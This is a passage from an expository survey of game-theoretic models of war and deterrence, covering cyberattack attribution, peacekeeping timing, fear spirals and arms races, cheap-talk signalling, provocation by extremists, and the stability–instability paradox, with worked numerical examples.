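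Seeking conclusive evidence of an attack can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When an apparent attack doesn't contain the code, a false alarm seems more likely than before, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from one in four to one in three.

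A defender can deter more attacks if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, for instance through a military doctrine that punishes commanders who ignore it. But it should not promise to retaliate more in every case. In one example, a strong warning sign is three times as likely after an attack as when nothing has happened, and a weak sign is equally likely either way. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either sign, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate three times in four after the strong sign and never after the weak one. Retaliating after the weak sign deters nothing, since an attacker is no more likely to face it than an innocent country. Some American writers have proposed holding governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. Baliga and colleagues warn that this would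 mean retaliating on weak evidence, and that the share of retaliation directed at innocent countries would grow as real attacks became rarer.

The same reasoning suggests that a conditional alliance should promise a firm response when the evidence is clear and restraint when it is not. This keeps most of the deterrence and offers less cover to a country that hopes to pass off its own attack as self-defence. But the model has only one defender, who never attacks, while in the exit game either side may be the aggressor. Baliga and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that mistaken attribution might stop a war from spreading. If countries both attack and defend, a wrongly accused country that cannot work out who hit it may not hit back at all.

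### Peacekeepers who arrive late

An alliance that works as intended helps one side, while peacekeepers stop the fighting for both. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suppose that everyone expects outsiders to end any war after T periods and impose a settlement, which gives each group a payoff of π′ per period from then on, no more than it would get from peace. A surprise attack brings an immediate gain, but the war that follows gives the attacker less than the settlement would.

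If outsiders can intervene before any fighting (T = 0), an attacker gets only the settlement, and peace is easy to keep. If they arrive even one period late, the attacker has already made its gain, and the intervention spares it the long war that would have punished it. Under common knowledge, a promise of delayed intervention therefore always makes peace harder to keep, and a shorter delay does more harm. Outsiders who cannot act before the fighting starts would do best to commit never to intervene.

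Under strategic risk, the rescue also benefits the victim. Once the settlement begins, it no longer matters who struck first, so the groups have less reason to strike out of fear. Whether this outweighs the extra greed depends on the war. Write f, w and s for what a surprise attacker, a side in an open war and a victim of surprise would get in the period when the outsiders might step in. Stepping in then, rather than one period later, makes peace easier to keep if

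f + w − s > π′.

Two wars can have the same total payoffs and still give opposite answers. For example, the two wars below both have the total payoffs of the basic game, with δ = 0.9, an open-war payoff of 4 per period and a settlement payoff of 5.5. In the first war, the victim never recovers and gets 3 in every period, while the attacker gets 15 in the first period and 5 in each later one. In the second, the victim recovers after the first period. The attacker gets 24 and the victim −6 in that period, and both get 4 in each later one.

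| | No intervention | After 5 periods | After 1 period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim never recovers, common knowledge | 6 | 6.30 | 6.45 |
| Victim never recovers, strategic risk | 7 | 6.70 | 6.55 |
| Victim recovers at once, common knowledge | 6 | 6.89 | 7.35 |
| Victim recovers at once, strategic risk | 7 | 7.89 | 8.35 |

In the first war, f + w − s is 6 in every period after the first, which is above 5.5. When π is 6.8, the groups would fight if they expected no peacekeepers, but can keep the peace if they expect peacekeepers to arrive after five periods. Earlier arrival, after one period, is better still. In the second war, f + w − s falls to 4. All the harm from a surprise attack happens in the first period, before peacekeepers arrive, so they cannot reduce the fear of being attacked and only shorten the attacker's punishment.

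Chassang and Padró i Miquel generalise this to wars in which the payoffs from open fighting are the same in every period. If the gap between attacker and victim keeps widening, promising intervention always helps, and earlier intervention helps more. If the gap narrows enough, only early intervention helps, and promising to intervene after a certain date is worse than promising nothing. A government deciding whether to pledge troops would therefore need to know whether the victims of a first strike can recover on their own, which it might guess from, for example, the terrain or how easily the groups can rearm.

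The result also depends on what the groups expect when they decide whether to attack. Unexpected peacekeepers cannot prevent a war, though they may shorten it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel leave out the costs of an intervention and the lives it saves once a war has begun, so a pledge that slightly weakens peace might still be worth making because it would help end wars that do break out.

Their outsiders are also entirely predictable. They come on a known date, succeed, and give both groups the same settlement. Blouin (2012), in *Peacekeeping*, instead treats peacekeepers as a military force that can choose to take one side, fight as a third side or stay inactive, depending on circumstances. Peacekeepers who reliably sided with the victim would work much like the conditional alliance, reducing fear without rescuing the attacker, but they would have to find out who had struck first.

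## How a few aggressive players can make everyone attack

In a global game, two rivals see nearly the same thing, so each can judge the other's position from its own. But governments are often unsure even whether the other side wants war. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this doubt and shows when it sets off the fear spiral that Hobbes described.

### Private costs of attacking

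Two players each choose once between peace and attack. Mutual peace is worth 0, c is again the cost of attacking, µ the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent and d the loss from being attacked while peaceful. With µ = 0.1 and d = 1, a player's payoffs are:

| | The other stays peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 0 | −1 |
| **Attack** | 0.1 − c | −c |

In the notation of the basic game, Π is 0, F is 0.1 − c, W is −c and S is −1.

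The players differ only in their cost c, and each knows only its own. Baliga and Sjöström had an arms race in mind, and c covers more than money. It is low for a leader who enjoys the prestige of nuclear weapons or has to please a constituency that wants them, and high for one who would rather spend the budget on fighting poverty. Since such things vary from leader to leader, the two costs are independent, and a player can't infer anything about its opponent's cost from its own.

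A player with a cost below 0.1 gains by attacking even a peaceful opponent, and is a committed attacker. For everyone else the decision depends on p, the chance that the other player attacks. Attacking is better when c is below

0.1 + 0.9p.

### The spiral, round by round

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Committed attackers are then 11 per cent of all players, and the other 89 per cent would rather have peace than attack a peaceful opponent. But everyone knows that p is at least 11 per cent, so players with costs below 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.2 attack too. That raises the minimum p to 22 per cent and the cutoff to 0.3. Each round adds another 11 per cent of players, which raises the cutoff by 0.1. Counting the committed attackers as the first round, the cutoff reaches 0.9 in the ninth, and everyone attacks.

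If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1.8, the spiral starts in the same way but soon dies out:

| Round | Cutoff, costs up to 0.9 | Share attacking | Cutoff, costs up to 1.8 | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 22% | 0.15 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.175 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.194 | 10.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.1996 | 11.1% |

With the wider range, raising the cutoff by 0.1 adds only half as many attackers, so each increase in the cutoff is half the size of the one before. The cutoff settles at 0.2, and 11 per cent of players attack although only 6 per cent are committed attackers. There is a 79 per cent chance that both players stay peaceful.

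In the lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) points out that a similar contagion spreads among peaceful players. In the wider range, 44 per cent of players have a cost above 1 and would not attack even if they were sure of being attacked. The chance of attack is therefore at most 56 per cent, so nobody with a cost above 0.6 attacks. Repeating the argument lowers this cutoff to 0.4, then 0.3, and eventually 0.2, where it meets the rising cutoff from the contagion of attack. In the narrower range no player is committed to peace, so the peaceful contagion cannot start.

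Near the boundary between these cases, a small change in the highest cost can greatly change how many players attack. If the highest cost is 1.1, half of all players attack, although only 9 per cent are committed attackers. If it is 1 or less, everyone attacks. The share who attack also rises with the loss from being attacked. With costs up to 1.8, raising this loss from 1 to 1.5 increases the share from 11 to 25 per cent.

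### What the spiral needs

Write G(c) for the share of players whose cost is below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, however small µ is, everyone attacks if

G(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that if everyone with a lower cost than yours attacks, your expected loss from staying peaceful is at least as large as your cost of attacking. The gain µ does not appear in it. If µ is 0.01 and costs run up to 0.9, only 1.1 per cent of players are committed attackers, yet the cutoff still reaches everyone, in the 25th round. If µ were exactly zero, peace would be an equilibrium.

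The share of players with low costs matters more. Suppose that µ is 0.1 and the highest cost is 0.9, but the share of players with a cost below c is (c/0.9)² instead of c/0.9. Committed attackers then make up 1.2 per cent of players, and the spiral stops when 1.6 per cent attack. Everyone attacking is also still an equilibrium, because no player with a cost of 0.9 or less would rather absorb an attack than strike back.

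For attacks to spread to everyone, costs also have to vary by small degrees. In an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, states were either greedy or wanted only security, and a few greedy states did not make the others arm. If 11 per cent of players were committed attackers and the rest had a cost of 0.5, the rest would attack only if p were above 44 per cent, so they could remain at peace with one another.

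Finally, the doubt has to be mutual. If everyone knew that B's cost was 0.5, A would have no reason to think that B was a committed attacker. B would face only an 11 per cent chance that A was one, which is too low to make B strike, so peace could hold the other 89 per cent of the time.

### Why this is not a global game

Both kinds of model eliminate choices step by step, but players hold different beliefs in each. Here, even a player with a cost of 0.85 believes there is an 11 per cent chance that the other is a committed attacker.

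The two models can therefore predict different outcomes for the same pair of players. If µ is 0.1, d is 1 and both players see a common cost with a tiny private error, they attack when the cost is below 0.55, the average of µ and d. Two players with a cost of 0.8 would keep the peace in this global game, but they attack when costs are private and run up to 0.9. Two players with a cost of 0.3 would attack in the global game, but they keep the peace when costs are private and run up to 1.8. Baliga and Sjöström note that risk dominance plays no part in their result.

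A global game needs only a tiny error to select one equilibrium, but a game with independent costs needs more uncertainty. If each player were almost sure that the other's cost was close to 0.5, peace and war would both be equilibria. Morris and Shin have shown that there can be a single equilibrium either because the players' payoffs are closely related or because the players are very unsure about each other.

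Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the spiral by having people play the arms race game once, for money. The group whose games met the multiplier condition did not build weapons significantly more often than the group whose games did not. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the theory predicts a large one, since everyone should build when the condition holds.

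### Leaders who need support at home

An aggressive minority can also raise the risk of war through domestic politics. Baliga and Sjöström summarise a model they built with David Lucca, in which each citizen has their own cost of war and supports a leader who did what that citizen would have done. The median citizen would match the other side's choice, so a leader who needs that citizen's support has good reason to match it too. Two full democracies are therefore more peaceful than two dictatorships, but a democracy responds to a growing threat more aggressively than a dictatorship does.

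In a limited democracy, the support of a hawkish minority is enough to keep a leader in office. Such a leader loses power only by staying peaceful when the other side attacks. Replacing any other kind of government with a limited democracy makes conflict more likely.

### Costless messages

Suppose each player can send a free, non-binding message before acting. Such messages seem unlikely to help, since even a player about to attack gains by sounding reassuring. Baliga and Sjöström show that the obvious honest arrangement, in which players with low costs say "Hawk" and players with high costs say "Dove", always ends in war when the multiplier condition holds.

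They found a less obvious arrangement that works. Take costs between 0 and 0.9 and a gain µ of 0.01, so that without messages everyone attacks. In the new equilibrium, the players with the lowest and the highest costs send the same message:

- Very tough players, with costs below 0.18, say Dove and then attack. They are 20 per cent of the total.
- Fairly tough players, with costs between 0.18 and 0.22, say Hawk. They are 4 per cent.
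- Peaceable players, with costs above 0.22, say Dove and stay peaceful unless the other says Hawk. They are 76 per cent.

If both players say Hawk, they keep the peace, because committed attackers never say Hawk. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both attack. If both say Dove, peaceable players stay peaceful and very tough ones attack.

Each group prefers its own plan. The table gives the average payoff from each plan to one player from each group.

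| Player's cost | Say Dove, then attack | Say Hawk, then match the other | Say Dove, stay peaceful unless the other says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **−0.042** | −0.048 | −0.200 |
| 0.2 | −0.192 | **−0.191** | −0.207 |
| 0.5 | −0.492 | −0.479 | **−0.220** |

A very tough player will attack anyway and wants an opponent who does not expect it. A peaceable player loses so much by attacking that it accepts some risk of being attacked when it does not attack. A player in between cares most about doing the same as its opponent. Saying Hawk usually leads to war, but it always lets this player know what its opponent will do. The advantage of saying Hawk is tiny here, 0.191 against 0.192, but it is enough to make the player choose it.

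The fairly tough players are few, but removing them stops the spiral. After both players say Dove, each thinks there is a 21 per cent chance that the other is very tough, so it would attack if its cost were below 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.21, or about 0.215. The very tough players have costs below 0.18 and the peaceable ones have costs above 0.217. Everyone in between has said Hawk, so only the very tough players attack after two Doves.

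With these messages, peace holds 58 per cent of the time instead of never, and every type of player is better off, including the very tough. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of peace approaches one as committed attackers become rarer. In the example, it does so slowly:

| Gain µ | Committed attackers | Chance of peace with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 58% |
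| 0.001 | 0.11% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 0.011% | 93% |

No equilibrium of this kind exists when µ is above about 0.086, so there is none in the original example, which has a gain of 0.1 and 11 per cent committed attackers. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might succeed in some cases where direct messages fail, but they leave this open.

Even when the messages work, peaceful players sometimes trust a very tough player and are attacked. This is unavoidable, since a committed attacker will never reveal itself, and any exchange of messages that prevents an otherwise certain war must leave some peaceful players open to attack. The players may also ignore the messages, since an equilibrium in which everyone does so always exists. In another equilibrium, of the same form as the one above, peace holds only about half the time.

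Baliga and Sjöström find all three strategies in the history of arms negotiations. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the battleship race continued. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of respecting it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the theory, since nobody can observe the leaders' costs.

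The laboratory evidence that messages help is better than the evidence for the spiral. In Khan's experiment, people who could exchange free-form messages chose to build weapons less often, even when the theory predicted an arms race without messages. But the theory gives no reason to expect messages to help in Schelling's case of an unreliable warning system, because they do not make radar more accurate.

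### Provocation by a third party

The sender may also be someone who wants a war. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an extremist in country A who benefits when A attacks but, like A's leader, would prefer B to stay peaceful. The extremist knows how costly A's leader finds an attack, but B's leader does not. His only choice is whether to make a public gesture, and everybody knows what he wants.

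One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. Another is the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants who, they write, had the support of Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

Even when the extremist is a known warmonger, B's leader can infer from a provocation that A is about to attack, because the extremist provokes selectively. Provoking B makes B more dangerous, which the extremist dislikes, so he does it only if it also pushes A's leader into attacking. If A's leader is already determined to attack, or too peaceful ever to be moved, the extremist does better to keep quiet.

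With costs spread between 0 and 1.8, µ = 0.1 and d = 1, B then attacks unless its cost is above 1. A has a 56 per cent chance of being attacked, so it attacks if its cost is below 0.6, and B's inference is correct. The extremist provokes when A's cost is between 0.22 and 0.6, which happens 21 per cent of the time.

The extremist's silence also alarms B. He keeps quiet only when A's leader is not one of the moderates he could have pushed into war. Most of those moderates would have kept the peace without him, so once B rules them out, A looks more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström compare his silence to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did not bark because it knew the intruder.

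| | No extremist | After a provocation | After silence | Average with an extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A attacks | 11% | 100% | 15% | 33% |
| Chance that B attacks | 11% | 56% | 13% | 22% |
| Chance of peace | 79% | 0% | 73% | 58% |

The chance that both attack rises from 1.2 to 13 per cent. Every type of leader in both countries is worse off, even the most aggressive, because each wants the other to hold back. The extremist gains only when A's cost is between 0.2 and 0.6. Otherwise he makes B more dangerous without changing what A does. A pacifist in his place could achieve nothing in this game. He would always want to calm both sides, so he would send the same message whatever A's leader was like, and B would learn nothing from it.

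The historian David Fromkin argued that terrorism can always be defeated, because its targets can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. In the model, a leader who refuses alone is worse off. If B has a cost of 0.5 and ignores a provocation, it loses 1 instead of 0.5, because A still attacks. The two leaders could do better if both ignored it, since the provocation reveals that A is not a committed attacker. But each would appeal for calm whether or not it meant to stay calm, so neither has reason to believe the other. Voters may also punish restraint. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis. They show that if a firm response wins a leader enough popularity, and costs are suitably spread, at least one leader would abandon any peaceful response to a provocation.

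Adding a second extremist, in country B, further reduces the chance of peace in the example, from 58 to 50 per cent. In general, a second extremist could raise or lower that chance, because each extremist's actions also reveal something about his own leader, which can make the other leader harder to provoke.

Khan also tested provocation, using a third party who could recommend a choice. In some versions more people chose the aggressive action after a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One explanation is that the players ignored the third party, which is also an equilibrium of the model.

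### Where messages fail

Baliga and Sjöström's messages work because the players are unsure about each other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) consider two countries that are unsure about their shared military situation. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if technology favours the attacker and a stag hunt if it favours the defender. As in a global game, each country gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance between attack and defence.

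In the basic game with S = 0, a country attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1/3. Suppose that F rises from 60 to 90 when technology favours attack, and that each country thinks the other's reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within one unit of its own. A country whose reading is below −1 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and attacks. A country whose reading is slightly higher fears that the other's is below −1, and attacks too. Each step of this reasoning adds a third of a unit to the cutoff below which a country attacks.

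Peace is never the dominant choice here, so no second chain of reasoning works down from high readings to stop the first, and the cutoff below which countries attack rises without limit. After about 300 steps it reaches 100. A country with that reading is certain that both sides are in a stag hunt, certain that the other side is certain of this, and so on through nearly a hundred levels, yet it still attacks.

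Acharya and Ramsay take this as support for offensive realism, the view that fear makes trust between states almost impossible, even when they all want only security. But the result depends on each country thinking it sufficiently likely that the other has the worse reading. In the basic game with S = 30, a country attacks only if the chance of being attacked is above 2/3. A 50% chance that the other has the worse reading is then too low to keep the spiral going, and peace can survive. The spiral would also stop if defence could become so strong that a country would rather be attacked first than attack at the same time.

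When the spiral does run its course, messages do much less than in Baliga and Sjöström's game. Acharya and Ramsay prove three results:

- In a version resembling Rubinstein's e-mail game, no exchange of messages prevents war.
- If only one country can speak, and has a finite number of messages to choose from, war is still certain.
- If both can speak, with two possible messages each, war is certain when attacking a peaceful neighbour costs a country little enough. Their proof covers any loss, Π − F, below a seventh of the preemptive incentive, as long as an attacker still prefers a peaceful victim. In the example that means a loss below 5.7, and the actual loss is 20, so the proof does not settle this case.

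Messages fail to reassure because neighbouring types want the same thing. There is a lowest reading at which a country would stay peaceful after some exchange of messages. A country with a slightly lower reading will attack, but it benefits just as much from a peaceful opponent, so it sends the same reassuring message as a country at the threshold, and the message reassures nobody. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, by contrast, a player's cost does not affect what it expects of the other, and players with different costs value certainty differently, which is why some of them say Hawk.

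Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit 1914, when governments misjudged how far military technology favoured attack, better than 1939, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. They do not know whether a richer exchange between two countries could succeed where one limited to two messages per country fails. They also leave aside costly signals, which they suspect would often work.

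## When a first-mover advantage does not produce a fear spiral

In the arms race game, each player acts before seeing what the other has done, and a peaceful player who is attacked has no choice but to suffer the attack. Real rivals often move in turn, and a government that finds foreign troops on a disputed border can choose to let them stay. Either difference can prevent a fear spiral, even when moving first is an advantage.

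### Moving in turn

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study two players who each suspect that the other may be a committed aggressor. The probability that the opponent is one is r. For illustration, an ordinary player gets Π = 1 from peace, F = 0.8 from attacking a peaceful opponent, W = 0 when both sides fight, and S = −1 from being attacked while peaceful.

If the players move at the same time and each expects an ordinary opponent to stay peaceful, staying peaceful is worth (1 − r) − r and attacking is worth 0.8(1 − r). A player therefore stays peaceful if r is at most 1/6 (about 0.17), the critical probability of this game. Even when r is below this threshold, both may attack because each expects the other to.

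Now let A move first, and let B see A's move before responding. If A attacks, B fights back, so A gets 0 instead of 0.8. A can no longer profit from surprise, and if B saw A's move perfectly, A would stay peaceful for any r up to 0.5.

But B may misread what it sees. Let q be the chance that B takes a peaceful act for an attack. (To keep the model simple, B always recognises a real attack.) If B strikes back at anything that looks hostile, peace is worth

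(1 − q)(1 − 2r) − q

to A, which stays peaceful as long as this is above zero.

| Order of moves | Chance of misreading, q | Highest r at which A stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | – | 0.17 |
| In turn | 0 | 0.50 |
| In turn | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| In turn | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| In turn | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| In turn | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Moving in turn removes A's reward for surprise but adds a risk q that B will punish A when A has not attacked. The two effects balance when q equals (F − W)/(Π − S), which is 0.4 here. Below that value, a visible first move makes peace easier to keep, and the benefit is greatest where the reward for surprise is largest. If F rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest r at which peace can hold falls from 0.17 to 0.05 when the players move together, but stays at 0.44 when they move in turn and q is 0.1.

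Moving in turn can also remove the equilibrium in which two ordinary players fight only because each expects the other to fight. When r is below 0.44 and q is 0.1, A can choose peace, because nine times in ten B will see this correctly and choose peace too, and otherwise B will attack by mistake.

The limit of 0.09 in the last row holds only if B acts on what it sees. A player with very poor information may sensibly ignore it. Suppose r is 0.08 for both players. When q is 0.43, an apparent attack raises B's estimate that A is an aggressor to 16.8 per cent, just above the critical value of 1/6, and B strikes. When q is 0.45, the estimate rises only to 16.2 per cent, and B does nothing. An ordinary B therefore attacks an ordinary A 43 per cent of the time in the first case and never in the second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon with the observation that moderately informative signals can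 be the worst.

### Misreadings that only one side knows about

When the game repeats and the players take turns moving first, the damage from a misreading depends on who knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the players care only about the current period but remember what they have learned about each other. Suppose that r = 0.1, q = 0.05, and both players are in fact ordinary.

If both players can see every misreading, they eventually settle into permanent peace. A player who knows that its rival misread a friendly act does not take the rival's retaliation as a sign of aggression. It keeps offering peace until the rival sees one offer correctly. One offer is enough to prove that the player is not a committed aggressor, because a committed aggressor never offers peace.

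If misreadings are private, one mistake in the first period leads to war in every later period. B misreads A's opening move, thinks it 69 per cent likely that A is an aggressor, and attacks when its turn to open comes. Because A does not know about the mistake, the attack raises its estimate that B is an aggressor from 10 to 53 per cent. A would offer peace only up to 47 per cent, so it attacks at its next turn. From then on, each expects the other to attack whether or not it is an aggressor, and neither learns anything more about the other.

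Acemoglu and Wolitzky see similar private interpretations in the dispute over Taiwan. Most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island as Speaker of the House was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

Forgetting can end such a trap. Suppose each generation knows only what the other side did last. Any of many misreadings could have started the current fighting, so after a while fighting is weak evidence of the enemy's character, and a player risks peace again. In the example, this happens every third period. If misreadings are five times rarer, with q = 0.01, fighting is stronger evidence that the enemy is aggressive, and the players try peace again only every twelfth period. The share of periods with an attack falls only from about 10 to 6 per cent, and it does not approach zero however rare misreadings become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare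 these cycles to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which broke out seven times between 1851 and 1902 and resumed in the 1940s. They find that ending the cycles would require reducing mistrust as well as misreading.

### Challenges and concessions

In *The strategy and technology of conflict*, the side that moves second has another way out, which is to give in. Two countries each hold half of a disputed territory. Each decides whether to challenge the other by sending troops to occupy part of its half, at a cost c that only the challenger knows. The rest follows three rules:

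- If neither challenges, nothing changes.
- If both challenge, there is a conflict. Each has an even chance of winning the whole territory, and each loses φ.
- If only one challenges, the other sees the claim and either concedes it or fights. In a fight, the challenger wins with probability 1/2 + a, where a is its first-mover advantage.

Thomas Schelling called a challenge such as moving troops into territory a strategic move, because it leaves the other side to decide whether there will be a war. The Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe and the West conceded it, and the United States made the same kind of claim by stationing troops in Western Europe. When both sides move into the same territory, neither can withdraw without disgrace. China and India began pushing forces into the disputed territory along their mountain border in 1958 and were at war by October 1962.

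A challenger claims exactly as much as the other side will concede. Suppose the value of a share of the land is its square root, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71. Resisting a challenge is worth 1/2 − a − φ. If a and φ are both 0.1, resisting is worth 0.3, the same as 9 per cent of the land. The challenger therefore demands the other 91 per cent and gets it without a fight.

In the usual notation, Π is 0.71, F is the value of what the challenger ends up with minus c, S is the value of what its victim keeps, and W is 1/2 − φ − c. A fear spiral is possible only if the preemptive incentive, W − S, exceeds the predatory incentive, F − Π, because only then does expecting a challenge make a player more willing to challenge. The table leaves out c, which lowers both incentives equally.

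| Cost of conflict, φ | Challenger's chance of winning | F − Π | W − S | Effect of expecting a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.10 | keener to hold back |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.40 | keener to challenge |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.20 | keener to hold back |

Challenges are strategic complements only when the losses from conflict (φ) are small and the first-mover advantage is large. When φ is 0.05, the challenger must win about 78 per cent of the time for this to hold. When φ is above about 0.21, no first-mover advantage is large enough, because a country that expects a challenge would rather lose land than also bear the losses of a war.

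A larger first-mover advantage increases both fear, the loss from staying peaceful when a neighbour challenges, and greed, the gain from challenging a peaceful neighbour. Fear grows faster because a country values the land it already has more than the land it might gain. If the territory is all or nothing, perhaps because national prestige depends on holding all of it, greed grows faster instead, and challenges are always strategic substitutes.

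When actions are substitutes, fear makes players more peaceful, which Baliga calls "deterrence by fear". This happens in the arms race game if attackers gain a lot and victims lose little. Suppose the costs of attacking are still spread evenly between 0 and 1.8, but an attacker gains µ = 1 from a peaceful opponent and the victim loses only d = 0.1. If players were sure of meeting a peaceful opponent, 56 per cent of them would attack. Because they may meet an attacker, those with the highest costs among them hold back. This encourages players with lower costs to attack, which deters more of the others, until 37 per cent attack. With the original values, fear raised the share instead.

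Looking ahead makes players more cautious too. A country that loses land has less left to lose and more to win back, so taking its land now makes it a more aggressive rival later. In one of the paper's examples, each side challenges with 20 per cent probability when the game is played once. When it is played twice, neither challenges in the first period, though a strong country that begins with very little land might still do so.

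### Why costlier conflict can bring more challenges

A higher cost of conflict does not always discourage challengers. Suppose a lone challenger wins 60 per cent of the time and the cost, c, is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.8. A negative cost means that the leader benefits at home from a confrontation.

| Cost of conflict, φ | Share of the land a lone challenger ends up with | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of conflict |
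|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 38% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 35% | 13% |

As the cost of conflict rises, the side that has to respond gives up more to avoid it, so the challenger gains more. At a cost of 0.4, the responding side gives up everything. Beyond that, a higher cost only worsens the outcome when both sides challenge, so challenges become rarer.

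Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that more destructive weapons can bring more conflict, but in their model the cause is fear, a rise in W − S. Here, W − S stays constant as φ rises to 0.4 because W and S fall by the same amount, and only the temptation F − Π grows. Both models predict that moderate destructiveness can be worse than either extreme, so counting wars would not show which is right. Observing the threatened side would, because it gives way in a contest of challenges but strikes in a contest of fear.

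The difference arises because a peaceful player in the bargaining game can always avoid war by conceding. *The strategy and technology of conflict* notes that if players instead feared surprise attacks that automatically led to war, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make attacks strategic complements.

Nikita Khrushchev seems to have understood the value of moving first. During the Berlin crisis, he told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but pointed out that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier.

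### The stability–instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that a more stable nuclear balance makes peace less stable at lower levels of violence. Rivals who are confident that neither will start a nuclear war feel freer to fight small wars. In the bargaining game, the prospect of heavy losses in war also encourages provocation, but only up to a point.

The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Rauchhaus (2009) found that pairs of nuclear states take more risks in minor disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found more low-level conflict only in pairs where one state had nuclear weapons and the other did not. They suggest this is because a state's interests expand once it has nuclear weapons, not because it uses them as a shield to attack stronger neighbours.

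Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that such studies compare nuclear rivals with every other pair of states, including pairs like Tanzania and Turkey that have nothing to fight about. Of the 44 pairs in their data in which both states had nuclear weapons, 25 had no conflict. They instead combined data on other pairs to estimate how much three pairs of rivals (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States) would have fought without nuclear weapons, and found that only one of the three fits the paradox.

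The motives are hard to establish even in the best-known case. During the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, India did not send its army across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Kapur cites the Indian army chief's explanation that India wanted international support, while Ganguly thinks India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between these explanations on the available evidence. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* nevertheless uses the paradox to explain much of the rivalry since Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

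### Which kind of conflict is it?

The most direct test is whether a government would hurry to move or back off if it learned that its rival was about to move. Where nobody can find that out, the bargaining game implies that military technology is a useful guide. Forts that could hold out for years gave an attacker little advantage, until mobile siege cannon appeared in France in the late 1400s. New fortresses with wide ditches and earthworks then made defence stronger again. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike make war very destructive but leave little advantage in moving first, so they should produce contests of nerve more often than fear spirals.

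However, governments act on their beliefs about technology, which can be wrong. Before the First World War, for example, Germany and Britain misjudged the advantage of attack.

Reassuring a rival helps when actions are complements, but it can aggravate a conflict when they are substitutes, because looking weak invites a challenge. Baliga quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who describes the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. The two cases also differ in which agitators can influence events. Baliga and Sjöström find that in chicken a hawkish extremist cannot change what the players do, but a pacifist can. A peace protest makes the pacifist's own leader back down and emboldens the other side, which can make peace less likely.

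New technology can also change the kind of conflict. A missile shield that makes war much less destructive could turn a contest of nerve into one driven by fear. A defence that mainly removes the first-mover advantage could do the opposite.

Better information about the other side's actions helps in both cases, though a small improvement is not always enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a one-sided deterrence game, in which the attacker gains by attacking whatever the defender does, and the defender wants to match the attacker's choice. Suppose the defender has the payoffs of the earlier example, and the attacker gets 1.5 from an unanswered attack, 1 from peace, 0 from mutual conflict and −1 if the defender retaliates against a peaceful act. When the chance of misreading a peaceful act falls from 0.45 to 0.1, the chance of an attack falls from 8 to 2 per cent, and the defender retaliates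 after 38 per cent of apparent attacks instead of 83 per cent. Reassurance would achieve nothing here. Making attack less profitable would not help either, because the defender would retaliate less often and the attacker would strike as often as before. In the security dilemma, a small improvement in very poor information can make things worse, as it did when q fell from 0.45 to 0.43.

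## Evidence from experiments and from the history of war

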